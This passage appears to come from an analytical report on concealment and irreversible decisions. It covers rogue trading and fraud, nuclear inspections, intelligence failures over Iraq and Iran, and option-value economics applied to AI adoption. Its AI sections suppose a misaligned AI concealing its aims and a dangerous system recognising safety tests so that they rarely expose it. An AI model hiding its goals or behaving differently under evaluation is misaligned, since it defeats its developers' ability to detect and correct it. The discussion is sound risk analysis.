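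The effect could have been the same if Leeson had made his bets through private contracts that required no payment until they expired. He would have had no daily margin to pay, SIMEX would have had no shortfall to write about, and London would first have learned of the losses when the final payment came due. Archegos came close to this while its bets were succeeding. As the shares rose, its gains let it take larger positions, so the danger it posed grew with its apparent wealth.

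Some hidden accumulations need hardly any upkeep. An employee who secretly copies confidential files can keep 10,000 of them as easily as ten. Copying may leave a record, but keeping the copies does not require growing payments from anyone else. The claim is therefore sound for losses and debts that require regular payments, and weak for anything a concealer can store with little upkeep or fund alone.

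### Remedies aimed at concealment

Capital requirements help a bank survive a loss but do not reveal it. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded from Barings that statistical returns will not generally give supervisors early warning of trading losses, and that supervisors should examine how a bank measures and controls its risks.

The inquiry's best-known lesson was to separate the people who trade from the people who record the trades. The High Court was less concerned by Leeson's double role, which it found was normal among small Singapore brokers and raised the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. The two views are compatible because the court was deciding what the auditors should have suspected, and an arrangement that people seldom abuse can still make abuse very easy to hide. Separation means a trader needs a second person to lie to hide unauthorised trades, so it offers little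 protection if that person takes orders from the trader, as Leeson's clerks did when they changed the prices.

Confirmation from a third party does not depend on the honesty of anyone inside the firm. In 2006 SEC investigators asked Madoff for his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the clearing house and discover the truth within days, but nobody followed up. At Barings, the High Court decided that the Singapore auditors, Deloitte & Touche, could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance had no open positions, which was the assumption Leeson was exploiting. But it found them negligent for missing a discrepancy in the 1993 accounts. A broker that collects more margin from customers than it passes on to the exchange should owe its customers more than the exchange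 owes it, and the balance sheet showed the reverse.

The timing of checks also matters, because Leeson and Lehman both knew when they had to look healthy. Reporting average debt over a quarter would have made Repo 105 much less useful, and an unannounced audit might have found account 88888 before the false entries went in. Random timing helps for the same reason as in the inspection game.

Trade reporting addresses the problem the banks had with Archegos, because a regulator that receives reports from every bank can calculate the total. American rules requiring reports of such swaps took effect later in 2021. Reports can still mislead when they cover only part of a position. The Osaka exchange published Barings' holdings every week, so Leeson's rivals could see how large they were, but many assumed he had offset them elsewhere.

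Concealment on this scale usually involves people who know or suspect something, such as a clerk or a controller. Rewards give them a reason to report it, which makes it riskier for a concealer to rely on them. Since 2010, American law has entitled people whose information leads to large SEC penalties to between 10% and 30% of the money collected. A reward would not have been enough in Madoff's case, because Markopolos had come forward without the promise of one and the SEC lacked only the will or the skill to check what he told it.

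## Covert weapons programmes: thresholds with concealment

Barings lost money the whole time Leeson was hiding his trades, but a secret weapons programme can run for years without harming the state's rivals. The harm comes when the state has a weapon it could use, because its rivals can then no longer threaten it as they did before.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model this as two states bargaining over something they both want. Suppose it is worth 1 a year, only state A has nuclear weapons, and A would have a 90% chance of winning a war. War would do each side lasting damage worth 0.1 a year. State B could expect nothing from fighting ($0.1 - 0.1 = 0$), so A can keep the whole amount without provoking a war. Now suppose A's chance of winning falls to 50% once B has nuclear weapons too. B could then expect 0.4 from fighting ($0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$), so A can keep at most 0.6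 without provoking a war. A's yearly share drops by 0.4 as soon as B has the weapons, however long B spent on its programme.

In practice the threshold is less sharp. The Soviet Union delayed its first nuclear test until it had enough material for more bombs, because it would have been vulnerable with only one. An unfinished programme can also be useful in negotiations, if other states will make concessions to stop it.

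### What inspectors count

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian uses. They can weigh a state's uranium, even though they cannot measure its government's intentions.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use the *significant quantity* to decide how much missing nuclear material matters. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* cites the agency's definition of this as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

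Inspectors must also find a diversion soon enough for other states to respond. *Detection time* is the longest period allowed between a diversion and its discovery. The closer the material is to being usable in a weapon, the shorter that period has to be.

In 1977 an advisory group proposed figures for both goals, along with a probability of detection and a probability of false alarm. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted these as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements.

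The probabilities matter because measurements are never exact. Inspectors calculate

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock},$$

and even an honest plant rarely gets exactly zero. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 significant quantities, and inspectors set the alarm so that an honest plant triggers it 5% of the time. A plant that diverts one significant quantity will then trigger it 95% of the time. At a large plant, where the standard deviation might be a whole significant quantity, the same rule would catch the same diversion only 26% of the time. Inspectors could make the alarm more sensitive, but they would then accuse more honest plants.

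None of this helps with material that inspectors do not know about.

### Programmes that outsiders underestimated

Intelligence agencies have made large errors in both directions.

| Programme | What Western agencies believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | A first test most likely by 1953, with a low chance of one in 1951 or 1952 | First test in August 1949 |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons before 1991 | A bomb was many years away | A much larger programme, perhaps a few years from a bomb |
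| Soviet biological weapons | Some violations of the ban | A vast programme with tens of thousands of staff |
| Iraqi weapons in 2002 | Chemical and biological stocks, and a reviving nuclear programme | No significant stocks, and no nuclear programme since 1991 |

The explanation for the mistake about the Soviet bomb comes from historians rather than an official inquiry. Bas and Coe draw on Michael Gordin and Jeffrey Richelson, who attribute it to very patchy information about Soviet progress and ignorance of how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme. Some analysts also thought that the United States controlled the supply of the necessary material. The test itself was much harder to hide, and American aircraft picked up its radioactive debris within days.

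Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear site and found the declared material in order. Iraq did its secret work elsewhere, including in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to grant them far wider powers. The agency concluded that it had relied too heavily on checking what states chose to declare. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places.

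The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspectors, and inspectors would have had little to count, because a laboratory can replace a small stock of bacteria by growing more. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. When Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the 1990s, they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Western governments learned the programme's true scale mainly from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

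### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it could make a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it got fissile material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

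Charles Duelfer, who led the search for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by about 1996. He also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, so the agencies had misjudged Iraq's capabilities more than its ambitions.

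A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed a lack of good information, poor analysis, and the agencies' failure to make clear how much they had assumed. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one informant, known as Curveball, who had invented his story. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but its remit did not cover how politicians had used them.

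In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that analysts had not spelled out their assumptions, tested rival explanations or looked for evidence against their own view. But he thought that better methods would mainly have made them less certain, and that it was still reasonable, on the evidence available, to think that Iraq probably had weapons programmes.

One reason was that Iraq had in fact hidden weapons. In 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, without keeping full records. Until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological programme, and it admitted making biological weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August.

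Because Iraq destroyed weapons in secret, it could not prove that they were gone. If a state makes 100 shells, lets inspectors watch it destroy 60 and secretly destroys the rest, the inspectors' records will show 40 missing, just as they would if the 40 were in a warehouse. Kamel himself told inspectors that the weapons no longer existed, but few people believed it.

By 2002 even Iraq's attempts to comply looked like deceit. American intelligence intercepted a conversation in which Iraqi officers discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi documents, concluded in 2006 that the regime had been trying to ensure it obeyed the UN.

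### Deliberate ambiguity

Iraq may also have wanted some of its enemies to remain unsure. Suppose a neighbour would gain 10 by invading an unarmed state and lose 40 by invading an armed one. It will hold back if it thinks the chance that the state is armed is more than

$$\frac{10}{10+40} = 20\%.$$

A state that keeps its neighbour's estimate above 20% gets the protection of weapons without having to build any.

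Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a small power that creates this kind of doubt by refusing a big power's inspections. They find that ambiguity is a substitute for weapons, so the small power has less reason to arm and proliferation is less likely. But ambiguity hides information, which can lead to harmful mistakes, and it does not always protect the small power from attack.

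The protection is particularly fragile if a state has two kinds of enemy, as in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*. One enemy attacks if it thinks the state is weak, and the other if it thinks the state is arming. Suppose the first attacks when it puts the chance of weapons below 20%. If a war would mean a loss of 30 for the second enemy but prevent a loss of 100, the second attacks when it puts the chance above 30%. The state is then safe only if both enemies' estimates stay between 20% and 30%. If the war would mean a loss of only 15, the second enemy attacks above 15%, and no shared estimate can deter both.

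Duelfer thought that Saddam wanted to deter Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s, while persuading the UN to lift sanctions. The model explains this position well, but not everything Iraq did. By the end of 2002 Iraq had readmitted inspectors and was officially denying that it had any weapons, both of which would tend to weaken a bluff.

### Attacking on suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails when states can see perfectly whether a rival is investing in weapons, because the threat of a preventive war deters the rival from starting. If the investment can stay hidden, the rival may be tempted to build the weapon and reveal it when it is too late to stop. Other states know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is building one.

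A simple version of this problem resembles the inspection game. Suppose again that a war costs the attacker 30 and prevents a loss of 100 if the target is secretly arming, and that the attacker has no evidence either way. If more than 30% of such states were arming, the attacker would always attack, so none of them would dare to arm. If fewer were, the attacker would never attack, and arming would be safe. In equilibrium, 30% of them arm, so seven attacks in ten hit a state that is not arming. If better weapons cut the cost of war to 10, the share that arms falls to 10%, and nine attacks in ten hit a state that is not arming.

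Bas and Coe consider a programme that everyone knows about but whose progress is uncertain. In their model, A attacks if the expected benefit of preventing the shift in power outweighs what it gives up by fighting now. If A values each year 90% as much as the year before, and $\lambda$ is the yearly chance that B gets the weapon, the condition with the earlier numbers is

$$9\lambda\,(0.4 - 0.2) > 0.2.$$

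Here 0.4 is the fall in A's chance of winning, the first 0.2 is the combined cost of war, and the second 0.2 is the difference between keeping everything and what A could expect from fighting. A therefore attacks if $\lambda$ is above about 11%. If war cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would never attack, even if it were certain that B would have the weapon within a year.

If $\lambda$ rises as the programme advances, A has a reason to wait, since it can put off war until B is close to succeeding. With perfect information, A could attack at the last moment, but when B hides its progress, A can only guess how close B is, and the guess may never be alarming enough to make A attack. B may then finish earlier than A expected, as the Soviet Union did.

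President Truman wrote a private note in 1946 about having plenty of atomic bombs and wanting to "drop one on Stalin", but the United States neither attacked nor prepared to. Other scholars attribute this to the material burden of such a war or to moral objections to it. Bas and Coe reply that the country rearmed within two years once it decided to. They suggest that it had seen no need to hurry because it expected its nuclear monopoly to last several more years. They accept that their model cannot show which explanation is right.

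Secrecy therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Hiding how far a known programme has got can delay an attack, which resembles the Soviet case. But the possibility of a hidden programme can provoke an attack on a state that has none, which resembles Iraq in 2003.

Iraq is also the main objection to acting on suspicion. Attacking is not irrational in the simple example, because a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 100 offsets the attacker's own loss of 30. But that calculation ignores the harm to the country attacked, and it depends on estimating the 30% correctly, which American intelligence failed to do in Iraq. Fear of a preventive attack can also start a war by itself. Bas and Coe discuss a disputed account of the 1967 Six-Day War that says Israel struck first because it interpreted Egyptian troop movements as the start of an attack on its nuclear programme.

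States may also be more cautious than these models suggest. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Some wars still happen, because a state cannot commit to not exploiting its future strength. But wars are rarer than in models where states foresee the shift, because states allow for their uncertainty and keep revising their estimates.

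### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Just before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, inspectors had a good estimate of the country's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kg, of which 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 440.9 kg. The 440.9 kg would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to an IAEA yardstick cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

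Inspectors knew much less about other parts of the programme. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and had since kept them out of the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to co-operate over undeclared nuclear material and sites.

The agency had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June, after the United States joined the attacks. Some later returned, and the IAEA told its board in November 2025 that it had carried out inspections at many of the facilities the strikes had missed. Iran did not let inspectors into the damaged ones. In September 2025 Iran agreed procedures for inspections, but it cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, the agency has reported inspections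 only at the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September.

As of June 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency could not say how much enriched uranium or how many centrifuges Iran had, where the uranium was, or whether enrichment had stopped. Inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets them rely on an earlier count, so they would have to work out again what was there. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

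Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran says talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). Four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy,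 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

In Bas and Coe's model, a state making slow progress may invite inspectors in to avoid an attack, while one making rapid progress has reason to keep them out. That would make Iran's refusal suspicious. But a state that expects more bombing also has an innocent reason to hide where its uranium is, so the refusal is weaker evidence than the model implies.

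The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so they probably slowed any attempt to build a weapon. But they also made the remaining danger harder to measure. The agency and Western powers believe that most of the highly enriched uranium survived. Before the strikes they had a precise figure for it, but their current estimate is more than a year old. Iran is partly responsible for this because it refuses to admit inspectors. The agency insists that the attacks did not suspend Iran's legal duty to let them in.

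### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The comparison between misaligned AI and concealed weapons programmes is weak in two respects. Weapons programmes are hidden by states, whose leaders can negotiate, fear sanctions and be overheard, whereas a misaligned AI would be both the danger and the agent hiding it. However, the AI's developers would have more access to it than weapons inspectors have to a state. They would own the computers it ran on, and could copy the system, examine its internal activity and test it thousands of times.

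Inspectors can also track nuclear material, which has to come from somewhere and can be weighed. An AI system's hidden aim can't be weighed, and someone can copy the system without anything going missing. Physics sets roughly how much material a bomb needs, which gives inspectors a "significant quantity" to watch for, but nobody knows what level of ability would let an AI system defeat its developers' attempts to control it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer match to AI, because outsiders had so little to count and learned its scale from people who had worked in it.

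## Acting before or after learning when harm is irreversible

A state that suspects its rival of building a bomb can attack at once or wait for better evidence. If it attacks needlessly or waits too long, it cannot undo the mistake. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for dams, forests and climate policy, and some have recently applied the same methods to AI.

### When the uncertainty ends

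Suppose a company can deploy a new technology this year, next year or never. Deploying now earns 10 this year. From next year the technology earns 20 if it turns out to be safe and loses 30 if it turns out to be harmful, with equal odds, and the company can never withdraw it. Deploying now is therefore worth

$$10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(20) - \tfrac{1}{2}(30) = 5.$$

The best plan depends on when the company finds out whether the technology is safe.

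| When the company finds out | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before this year's decision | Deploy now if safe, otherwise never | 15 |
| Between this year's decision and next year's | Wait, then deploy if safe | 10 |
| Too late to matter | Deploy now | 5 |

The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels pioneered this kind of comparison in climate models in 1992. Ha-Duong (1998) explains in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* that in *learn then act*, the uncertainty ends before the first decision, while in *act then learn*, it ends between the first decision and a later one. The gap between them, 5 in this example, is the value of knowing the answer at the start. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) extends the second phrase to "act then learn, then act again", which better describes a policy that people can keep revising.

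Economists use "act then learn" and "learn then act" in different senses. For Manne and Richels, a company that waits a year and then decides is in the act-then-learn case, because waiting was its first act. Other economists use the phrases for strategies. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), for example, use "learn then act" in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* to mean putting off preventive effort until the science improves.

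The meaning of "act" also depends on the subject. In climate policy it usually means cutting emissions, so learning first means continuing to emit. With a new technology it usually means deploying it, so learning first means holding back. Following the advice to "learn first" can therefore mean taking a risk in one field and avoiding it in the other.

### Quasi-option value

If the company waits but learns nothing, it faces an expected loss of 5 from deploying next year, so it never deploys and gets 0. If it waits and learns everything, it deploys only in the safe case and can expect 10. The difference is the *quasi-option value*, the value of expected learning, given that the company has not yet taken the irreversible step:

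$$10 - 0 = 10.$$

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax that corrects the common mistake of ignoring learning. An analyst who makes this mistake values deploying now at 5 and waiting at 0, and recommends deployment. A tax of 10 on deploying now reduces its value to −5, so the analyst recommends waiting. An analyst who has already included learning values waiting at 10 and shouldn't add the tax, which would count learning twice.

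An irreversible step can be worth taking despite the tax. If deploying earned 16 in the first year instead of 10, it would be worth 11 in total, compared with 10 for waiting, so the company should go ahead. Learning also doesn't favour waiting if the company can reverse its decision. If it could withdraw a harmful technology before the loss of 30, deploying now would be worth $10 + \tfrac{1}{2}(20) = 20$, twice as much as waiting.

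Financial economists use a related measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, that treats an investment like a financial option. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of the best plan when the company can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it must choose now or never. Here that is

$$\max(5, 10) - \max(5, 0) = 5.$$

Quasi-option value measures how much learning is worth to a company that waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much better off the company is for being able to wait. Both lead to the same decision. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* uses the name "quasi-option value" for the gain from waiting over the best immediate choice, which is also 5 here. Published figures under that name may therefore not be comparable.

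### Why learning does not always favour caution

The *irreversibility effect* is the tendency for keeping options open to become more worthwhile when one expects to learn more later. It holds in the company's case, where the choice is all or nothing, but *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions change when development can be partial.

The reason is easier to see with a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the technology is harmful. Deploying next year would bring an expected $20(1-p) - 30p = 20 - 50p$. If that is positive, a company that waits will deploy anyway and end up in the same position as one that deployed early. If it is negative, the company that waited avoids the loss. Leaving aside the first year's 10, the future advantage of having deployed early is therefore

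$$D(p) = \min(0,\; 20 - 50p).$$

Without learning, $p$ stays at one half and $D$ is −5. With full learning, $p$ becomes either 0 or 1, so $D$ is either 0 or −30, and its average is −15. Once the 10 is added back, deploying now has an advantage of 5 over waiting if there is no learning and a disadvantage of 5 if there is full learning. Learning spreads out the company's beliefs without changing their average, which lowers the average of $D$ because its graph is concave (it bends downwards).

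Larry Epstein generalised this reasoning in 1980. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that his condition concerns how much future value changes when someone does slightly more today. The prospect of better information favours doing less today if that quantity is a concave function of the probabilities, and doing more if it is convex. If it is neither, the condition gives no answer. Ulph and Ulph showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither the concave nor the convex condition. In their empirical model, under most assumptions, the prospect of learning reduced how much people should cut emissions now.

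Cutting emissions can be irreversible too. A power company cannot recover the cost of a low-emission plant that turns out to be unnecessary. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the trade-off between emitting less to avoid permanent damage and investing less to avoid wasting equipment.

Suppose a country can spend 10 on equipment that would prevent 25 of harm if the climate is very sensitive and none if it isn't, with equal odds. Building now is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(25) - 10 = 2.5$. If the country waits until it knows how sensitive the climate is, it builds only if the equipment is useful, but by then the equipment can prevent only a smaller harm $H$. Waiting is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(H - 10)$, which is more than 2.5 if $H$ is above 15. The country should therefore wait unless the delay would make at least 10 of the 25 unavoidable.

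Building a dam both sinks money and floods a valley, so both kinds of irreversibility are reasons to wait. In climate policy they conflict, because cutting emissions sinks money while delaying the cuts allows irreversible damage. Holding back a new technology usually requires no large investment, so the case for learning first is clearer, although the delay still costs whatever the technology would have earned.

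The effect of learning also depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues consider a good that may prove toxic, with harm that grows with the total amount people have consumed. If scientists will later measure the harm, people can adjust their consumption to it, which is a reason to cut less now. But because their later consumption will depend on what scientists discover, people also bear more risk in the future, which is a reason to cut more now. The second effect wins only if people's *prudence*, which governs how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier, is greater than twice their aversion to risk. In a standard family of utility functions with relative risk aversion $\gamma$, risk aversion at consumption $x$ is $\gamma/x$ and prudence is $(\gamma+1)/x$. The condition is therefore

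$$\gamma + 1 > 2\gamma, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma < 1.$$

Many economic models assume a $\gamma$ above 1, which would make the prospect of learning a reason for less prevention now.

Expecting to learn more later does not always change the best decision now. *The curious role of "learning" in climate policy* (Webster, 2002) showed that it does so only if today's action changes the marginal costs or damages of future action. In Webster's model of climate and the economy, that link was so weak that the best current policy was the same whether or not the uncertainty would later be resolved. Webster warned that most such models leave out potentially important links of this kind.

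Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect holds widely and that economists have exaggerated the exceptions. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, because Narain and colleagues count the effect as holding whenever better information moves the first decision closer to the one that leaves the most freedom later. They also point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still show the effect. This does not change what Ulph and Ulph calculated for warming.

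### How much learning is worth in climate policy

Ha-Duong estimated the size of the effect using a simplified model with two decisions. Governments first choose between sharp early cuts in emissions and two decades close to business as usual. In 2020, they choose whether to limit carbon dioxide to 450 or 550 parts per million. The model includes a 10% chance that climate damage will be 7.8 times what it would otherwise be.

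In the central case, early cuts cost more than delay. The extra cost is 0.51% of the world's 1990 output if governments expect to learn nothing, and 0.26% if they expect to know the damage by 2020. The difference, about $50 billion, is the option value of early cuts.

Ha-Duong ran the model with ten sets of assumptions, and the option value of early cuts was positive in six. In the other four, early cuts were already the cheaper choice, and learning reduced their advantage. In every run, being able to adjust in 2020 reduced the cost of a wrong first choice, whichever it was. Learning never changed which choice was best. Ha-Duong says this is because the model had only two options, and that including intermediate levels of cuts could have shown smaller adjustments. The paper puts the option value at about half the cost in every run, but its results range from 3% to 70%.

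### Waiting when the harm can hide

The company's example assumed that a year of waiting would settle the question. Suppose instead that a harmful technology can conceal the harm, so that waiting reveals it only with probability $r$, and that a safe technology never causes a false alarm. If the company waits and then deploys unless it has found a problem, it can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)(30) = 15r - 5.$$

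This exceeds the 5 from deploying now only if $r$, the company's chance of discovering the harm, is above 2/3. Below that, the company does better to deploy now, taking the first year's 10 and accepting the risk.

Now suppose the possible loss is 60. Deploying now is worth −10, and waiting a year and then deploying unless a problem appears is worth $30r - 20$. If $r$ is below 2/3, both values are negative, so the company should never deploy, even after a year without bad news.

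| Chance that waiting reveals harm | Value of waiting, then deploying if nothing appears (loss of 30) | Best choice | The same plan with a loss of 60 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | Wait | 10 | Wait |
| 80% | 7 | Wait | 4 | Wait |
| 50% | 2.5 | Deploy now | −5 | Never deploy |
| 0% | −5 | Deploy now | −20 | Never deploy |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real technology, and both examples give 2/3 only by coincidence. For a loss of $L$, waiting beats deploying now if $r > 20/L$ and beats refusing if $r > 1 - 20/L$. Concealment therefore weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't always strengthen the case for caution. When waiting reveals too little, the company has to choose between deploying and refusing, and the better choice depends on the size of the possible loss.

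The calculation also assumes that the company knows $r$. In the earlier example of repeated safety tests, ten tests exposed a dangerous system 97% of the time if the system could not recognise tests, but only 14% of the time if it recognised 95% of them. A company facing a loss of 60 would be right to rely on tests that the system could not recognise. If it relied on the weaker tests, believing they were as good, it could expect to lose 15.8. It could expect to lose 10 if it deployed without any tests, because it would at least gain the first year's earnings, and nothing if it refused to deploy.

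### Two models of adopting AI

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that happens independently of development from learning that requires it. Biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling the trees, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil there is. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger, though a few exploratory wells may be enough.

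Two economic models of AI differ on whether society has to use AI to learn about its harms. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns as time passes, however little it uses AI. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which society discovers harms only by using AI.

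In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, AI may or may not lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors of the economy. Each year without one makes people more confident that it will never happen. If $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the odds after $t$ quiet years are

$$\frac{\mu_t}{1-\mu_t} = \frac{\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}\, e^{-\lambda t}.$$

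With their figures of $\mu_0 = 20\%$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the probability falls to 8.4% after 20 quiet years and 3.3% after 40.

If the disaster happens, each sector that uses AI has a probability $\eta$ of being unable to switch back. A sector should adopt AI when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left(\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta - 1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right).$$

The left side is the extra output from using AI, with quality $Q_N$, instead of the old technology, with quality $Q_O$. On the right, $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector. The bracket is the long-term loss from being trapped, where $\delta$ is the damage relative to output, $\rho$ is the discount rate and the $g$'s are the two technologies' growth rates. Sectors where AI could do little damage should therefore adopt it first.

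In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman set $\eta$ at one half and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If AI improves by 2.6% a year and the old technology by 2%, every sector should be using AI after about 40 years. If AI improves by 3.8% a year, that takes almost 60 years. With this faster growth, their formula implies that the first sectors should adopt AI after about 9 years instead of 18, but that the most dangerous sectors should wait longer because the damage grows along with AI's abilities. Companies left to themselves would adopt AI sooner than they should because they bear only part of the damage.

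Gans uses two periods. Adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit of $b$ per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger harm $d$. The chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If society can reverse its decision, adopting fully at first and stopping if harm appears is worth

$$b - \mu d + \beta(1-\mu)b,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the second period. With $b = 1$, $d = 3$ and $\beta = 0.9$, this is positive as long as the probability of harm is below 49%. Without learning, the limit would be 33%. (Gans's paper prints the general limit with a minus sign where this expression gives a plus.)

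The same figures show how much depends on the two assumptions. The laboratory here has an even chance of finding harm that exists.

| What can reveal harm | Reversible? | Best initial adoption if harm is 30% likely | If harm is 35% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Use | No | 59% | 46% |
| Laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

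A small change in the assumptions can thus move the best policy from no adoption to full adoption, even if the possible benefit and harm stay the same. Neither model shows which assumptions are right for AI, and the answer probably differs between harms. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Gans also observes that a laboratory may miss harms that depend on how people respond, such as the long-term effects of a social media algorithm. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider existential risk, and accept that early use could increase risk or help people learn. OpenAI's policy of releasing systems step by step relies on learning by doing.

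Concealment weakens the case for optimism in both models. If it made quiet years only a fifth as informative, 20 of them would reduce the 20% probability of danger in Acemoglu and Lensman's model only to 17%. In Gans's model, full adoption always reveals any harm by the end of the first period. If the harm stayed hidden however widely people used AI, the second and third rows of the table would become the same as the first, and a planner who thought harm 35% likely would have no reason to adopt AI in order to learn. Even when use reveals the harm, Gans's planner must accept a period of damage to learn about it, which is reasonable only if society can survive the damage and then stop using AI.

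## Learning about a threshold whose position is unknown

A company that delays a new technology hopes to learn whether it is harmful before deploying it, but often the only way to learn where a threshold lies is to move towards it. Nævdal and Vislie (2013), in *Resource Depletion and Capital Accumulation under Catastrophic Risk*, compare this to driving in the dark with a hole somewhere ahead. A sensible driver slows down, but also knows that the road already covered had no hole. Economists have built two families of models that differ in how much can be inferred from having travelled safely so far.

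### What a quiet year proves

In the *hazard-rate approach*, a catastrophe can happen in any year, with a probability that depends on the current state. If the probability is 2% a year at a stock of 40, it is 2% in the first year at that level and still 2% in the fifty-first. The chance of getting through the first fifty years without a catastrophe is 36%, but doing so would provide no new information about the risk, and holding the stock at 40 would never become safe.

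In the *unknown-threshold approach*, the catastrophe happens as soon as the stock passes a critical level that nobody knows in advance. The economist Murray Kemp used this approach in 1976 to study how fast to eat a cake of unknown size, and Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel applied it to natural catastrophes in the 1990s. If the stock reaches 40 and nothing happens, the threshold must be higher, so staying at 40 is safe forever.

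Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Once the stock has safely passed 40, the threshold must be in the remaining 60 units, so the chance that the next 10 units trigger the catastrophe is

$$\frac{10}{100-40} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

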